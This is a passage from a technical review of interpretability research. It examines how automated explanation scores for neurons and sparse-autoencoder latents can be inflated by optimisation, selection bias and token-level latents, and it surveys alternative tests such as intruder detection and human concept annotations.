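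which is the direction that a linear regression of $s$ on the neurons would find. Each adjustment therefore moves towards a linear detector for whatever the current explanation describes. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer, so with only a few hundred tokens, some direction would match almost any pattern exactly. A high score is informative only on passages that played no part in the fitting.

In layer 10, the optimised directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that 0.718 is better than about 98.5% of the neuron scores. This suggests that limitations of the explainer and scorer don't fully account for the low neuron scores, since the same procedure could explain other directions in the layer quite well.

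A high score for directions found by search does not show that the model uses them. The search favours directions that the explainer and scorer handle best, which probably include directions for individual words. Even random networks carry information about which token they are processing, so a similar search might succeed on them too. Searches from different starting points could also end at the same few easy directions without lowering the average score. Comparing the directions' cosine similarities would reveal such repeats, but it would not reveal a set of different directions that each respond to one common word. OpenAI did not report these problems, but they could affect any search of this kind.

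### Training an explainer against a simulator

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024), Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce optimised the explainer instead. They described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations.

The team first had GPT-4o mini write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. A simulator scored each candidate by how well it predicted activations on 20 new top-activating passages and five random ones. The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o mini to produce the highest-scoring description directly. For the final database, the fine-tuned explainer wrote 25 candidates for each polarity of each neuron, and the team kept the one with the highest simulator score.

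The choice among candidates can make a large difference. Five descriptions of one neuron scored 0.04, 0.28, 0.86, 0.01 and 0.08. The neuron responds to fragments such as "ab" and "LAB", and only the description that scored 0.86 listed them. Another candidate mentioned technical documentation, which was just the source of some of the passages. The selected description is the most informative of the five, so the optimisation worked as intended here.

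The best candidate's score rose with the number of candidates, closely following a power law. Simply generating more candidates can therefore raise the reported scores for the same neurons, so a fair comparison between units needs the same number of candidates for each.

On the team's own metric, the automated descriptions averaged 0.61 and human descriptions 0.55, but the metric probably favoured the automated ones. So that scoring would take less compute, the team had trained the simulator, another copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on pairs of machine-written descriptions and true activations. The second of two training stages used the descriptions that the first-stage simulator had scored highest. The simulator could thus learn which activations usually go with this explainer's phrases, but it had no such training on the human annotators' phrasing.

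One of Choi and colleagues' examples is a neuron for reinforcement learning. The automated description, "technical terms related to reinforcement learning" with three sample terms, scored 0.83. The human description also named reinforcement learning and gave seven examples, but scored 0.74. This difference of 0.09 is larger than the average gap between machine and human descriptions, although a reader would learn much the same from either one. The team describes the two sets of descriptions as qualitatively similar.

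Atkinson and Feucht report that SASC, a method by Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and colleagues for describing units in the language model BERT, also produced descriptions that scored higher than human ones on its own test. In OpenAI's 2023 study, by contrast, GPT-4's explanations scored lower than those written by contractors. Automated explanations may have improved, or they may have adapted to the scorers, and we can't tell which by comparing scores on the metric being optimised. No one has shown that the Transluce explainer exploits its simulator in ways that mislead readers. Researchers could test this directly by having people predict a neuron's activations from each kind of description.

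Natural-language autoencoders train the describer end to end. Their objective is to reconstruct an activation from its description, which is close to optimising an explanation score. According to *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026), researchers dispute whether such descriptions reflect the network under study or the describer's own knowledge.

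### Choosing the best of several dictionaries

The dictionary designs in SAEBench learn from reconstruction and sparsity, and none includes an explanation score in its training loss. But researchers optimise for the score if they train several versions and publish the one that scores best.

Suppose ten designs are equally good, and each gets one score with random noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If the noise follows a bell curve with density $\varphi$ and cumulative probability $\Phi$, the best score will on average exceed the true value by

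$$10\,\sigma\int z\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{9}\,dz\approx 1.54\,\sigma .$$

With five designs the excess is 1.16σ, and with 100 it is 2.51σ. A team that tries ten settings of its own method but runs the rival method only once unintentionally gains this advantage.

For SAEBench, Chanin's standard deviation of 0.004 between reruns would give the best of ten a lead of about 0.006, or about 0.017 with 128 latents per autoencoder instead of 1,000. Random variation in training adds to both figures.

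If the designs really do differ, part of the winner's lead will be real. With bell-curve distributions, that part is on average

$$\frac{V_{\text{design}}}{V_{\text{design}}+V_{\text{noise}}} .$$

In Chanin's comparison of four Matryoshka variants, differences between variants accounted for 16% of the variance in autointerp scores. If we take that figure at face value, only about a sixth of a winning variant's lead at one checkpoint would be real. The true share is probably higher, because the autoencoders were still improving between checkpoints.

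Rescoring the winner on a new sample of latents removes the bias from a lucky first sample, but not from a lucky training run. Removing that bias requires training the design again. The calculation shows how large the bias can be, but doesn't show that any particular published ranking is wrong.

Jin and colleagues' experiment with an indiscriminate penalty, described earlier, comes closer to showing actual harm, because the version with the highest autointerp score damaged the reconstruction most.

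*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* cites two 2023 studies, by Nanfack and colleagues and by Srivastava and colleagues, as showing that explanations based only on a neuron's highest activations are easy to manipulate. Those studies concern deliberate manipulation, which is different from the gradual effect of choosing high-scoring designs.

Training a dictionary directly on an explanation score would take a lot of compute, because every update would need new explanations and simulations. It is technically possible, since OpenAI's trick of holding the simulated activations fixed would also work for a latent's encoder. Such training might push a dictionary towards one latent per token, but this is untested.

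### Interpretability and steering

Optimising for the score would matter less if higher scores reliably came with other benefits, such as better steering. Steering changes what a model writes by adding a latent's decoder direction to its activations. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders to test whether higher scores go with better steering. The autoencoders covered three models, five designs and six levels of L0, and each had about 16,000 latents.

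The interpretability measure was SAEBench's autointerp score. For steering, the team took 100 latents from each autoencoder and had the model respond to instructions while they added the latent's direction. A judge rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept ($C$), followed the instruction ($I$) and read fluently ($F$). The steering score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{\frac1C+\frac1I+\frac1F},$$

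so one bad rating has a large effect. Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1, whereas their ordinary average is 1.5.

The team compared every pair of autoencoders and counted how often the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs where the two rankings agree minus the share where they disagree, was 0.298 over all 90 autoencoders (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable autoencoder steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

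The relationship was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries.

| L0 | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row covers only 15 autoencoders, and unrelated rankings of 15 items would usually give values between about −0.37 and 0.37. Only the first row falls outside that range. The average over the six rows is 0.17, and its confidence interval includes zero. Someone choosing between designs at the same L0 therefore has little evidence that the more interpretable one will steer better.

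A weak relationship is to be expected, because steering depends on a latent's decoder direction, which the autointerp score does not test. Noise in both scores also weakens the measured relationship, particularly because each steering score is based on a few instructions per latent.

Wang and colleagues then looked for the latents that steer best. For each latent, they measured how much amplifying it changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens:

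$$\Delta C_k=C_k(p_{\text{amplified}})-C_k(p_{\text{normal}}),\qquad C_k(p)=-\frac1k\sum_{j\in\text{top }k}\log p_j .$$

Choosing latents with large changes in either direction improved steering scores by an average of 52.5% over the best earlier selection method. After this selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering was about zero.

The paper interprets this to mean that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the most effective steering latents. However, according to its description of the procedure, the second comparison uses the gain in steering from selecting better latents. A dictionary that already steered well had less room to gain, which could hide a remaining relationship between interpretability and the final steering score. The first result is still enough to show that the autointerp score is a poor substitute for testing steering directly.

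### Latents that reappear across training runs

Researchers may also want latents that reflect the network rather than chance differences in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained nine autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same text in the same order, so only the random starting weights differed.

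The latents of two autoencoders were paired one to one to maximise their average cosine similarity. A latent counted as shared if its encoder and decoder directions were matched to the same partner, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. Two autoencoders shared 42% of their latents. When all nine were compared, about 35% of the latents in a typical autoencoder still had no counterpart in any other. Two runs of a larger dictionary for Llama 3 8B shared only 30%.

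Latents that appeared in more runs had higher detection scores on average, so the score is somewhat informative about stability. But many latents found in only one run also scored well. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865, although the most similar latent in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. A high score therefore does not show that another training run would find the same latent, and a dictionary can miss latents that would have been easy to explain.

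The link may arise partly because simple latents, such as those for common words, could be both stable and easy to explain, like the single-amino-acid latents in Jedryszek and Crook's protein model.

Larger dictionaries can score higher but be less stable. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries shared a smaller fraction of their latents between runs, while in SAEBench larger dictionaries had higher autointerp scores. A researcher who chose the width with the best score would probably get a dictionary that depends more on its random initialisation.

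### Dominant latents and duplicated directions

Most benchmarks give every latent equal weight in the average, although some account for far more of the activity than others. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* argues that this can hide problems. It starts from what a dictionary would need if people are to use its latents as the basic units of an explanation:

- each latent stands for one concept
- each concept has only one latent
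- the latents cover all the concepts
- no latent goes unused
- few latents are active on any one input

An explanation score mainly addresses the first requirement. To test it more carefully, the paper defines a latent's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation,

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j|f_j(x)|},$$

and divides each dictionary into quarters by average dominance. The judge receives an explanation and three passages with low, medium and high activation, and has to put them in order. Guessing would succeed one time in six.

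Ranking contexts by activation strength tests more of an explanation than asking whether the latent fires. For 80 synthetic latents, the paper compared the correct explanation with one that swapped the contexts for medium and high activation. The ranking test scored the correct explanation higher for all 80 latents, and a version of simulation scoring did so for 67. Yes-or-no scoring did so for at most 22, because the swap doesn't affect which contexts make the latent fire.

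Across more than 600 autoencoders, the judge ranked the passages correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of latents and 64.1% for the rest. The average gap is small, but it persisted when the paper matched latents by firing rate, asked for longer explanations, or switched explainers and judges. In a test on synthetic data with known concepts, which used no language model, the dominant latents were also less confined to one concept.

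The gap matters more when comparing designs, because its size varies between them. Averaged over the four quarters, BatchTopK scored 65.9% and Gated 59.5%, but in the most dominant quarter they scored 61.5% and 60.8%. BatchTopK's lead comes almost entirely from latents that account for less of the activity. L0 may explain part of this pattern, since the Gated autoencoders used default settings that made them less sparse.

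The result also does not establish that the latents that most affect the model's predictions are the least interpretable, because a latent can be strongly active and have little effect on those predictions.

Explanation scores are computed one latent at a time, so they cannot detect duplication. The paper found that dominant latents were also more likely to have a near-duplicate, meaning another latent with a decoder similarity above 0.7. In the median autoencoder, dominant latents had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average active latent.

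In an example from Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first fired on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven in common. Both could get accurate, distinct explanations, but their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, and adding either one raised the probability of the same next token, "aim", on most of the prompts tested. Someone reading the explanations would expect the latents to play different roles in the model and would miss the similarity in their effects.

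### Tests that are harder to optimise against

In intruder detection, a judge picks out the one passage that doesn't activate a latent. The method uses no written explanation, so an explainer like Transluce's cannot raise the score by learning which wording a simulator responds to.

The test is also harder to pass when a unit has several meanings. Suppose a unit fires equally often on Socrates and on Los Angeles. An explanation that lists both could earn a high simulation score. In an intruder test with four activating passages, all four would be about the same subject only one time in eight. Otherwise, the judge has to notice that the passages form two groups and that the intruder belongs to neither.

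For real latents, intruder results agree only partly with detection scores. But intruder detection still favours token-level latents, since a passage without the word "papers" stands out among four that contain it. A dictionary with one latent per token would therefore score very well.

Another option is to test explainers on units whose meaning is known in advance. Atkinson and Feucht describe such a test of SASC, in which each artificial unit measured how close a text was to a chosen phrase, such as "contains sarcasm". SASC recovered 88% of the meanings, and about 67% when the researchers added heavy noise or restricted the text it could draw on. They caution that the text came from the same dataset as the phrases, which may have made the task easier. This kind of test can reveal when an explainer has only learned to produce explanations that score well, but it can't show whether a real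 dictionary's latents have simple meanings.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared latents with existing human labels. They studied autoencoders for the image models CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs labelled with attributes such as a striped belly, and everyday scenes labelled with the objects in them. For each label, they looked for up to three latents that together fire on the labelled images and no others, and measured the match by F1 score. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so the team subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

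They then checked whether the matched latents respond to the concept itself. An image editor changed one attribute of a bird, for instance from a solid breast to a spotted one, and left the rest of the picture alone. The latents matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "solid" should switch off. If $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ are the average changes in the two groups, the perturbation score is

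$$\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}} .$$

If the first group switches on in 30% of image pairs and the second switches off in 20%, the score is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5.

Both measures clearly separated trained autoencoders from an untrained one, and the untrained one's perturbation score was close to zero. Three existing measures failed this check on at least one dataset, and one of them scored the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained ones. The comparison by Klotz and colleagues did not include scores based on written explanations, so it doesn't show how an autointerp score would have done.

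The two measures sometimes disagreed. For TopK autoencoders on the bird images, the match with human labels kept improving up to 2,048 latents, while the perturbation score peaked early and then fell sharply. Choosing the dictionary size by label match alone would have produced latents that respond less reliably when the attribute changes.

Researchers could still optimise for these tests, most simply by training on the labels. Klotz and colleagues trained ordinary linear classifiers this way to find an upper limit, and every autoencoder scored well below it on the bird images. The tests also use a fixed list of concepts, so a clear latent gets no credit if its concept is not labelled.
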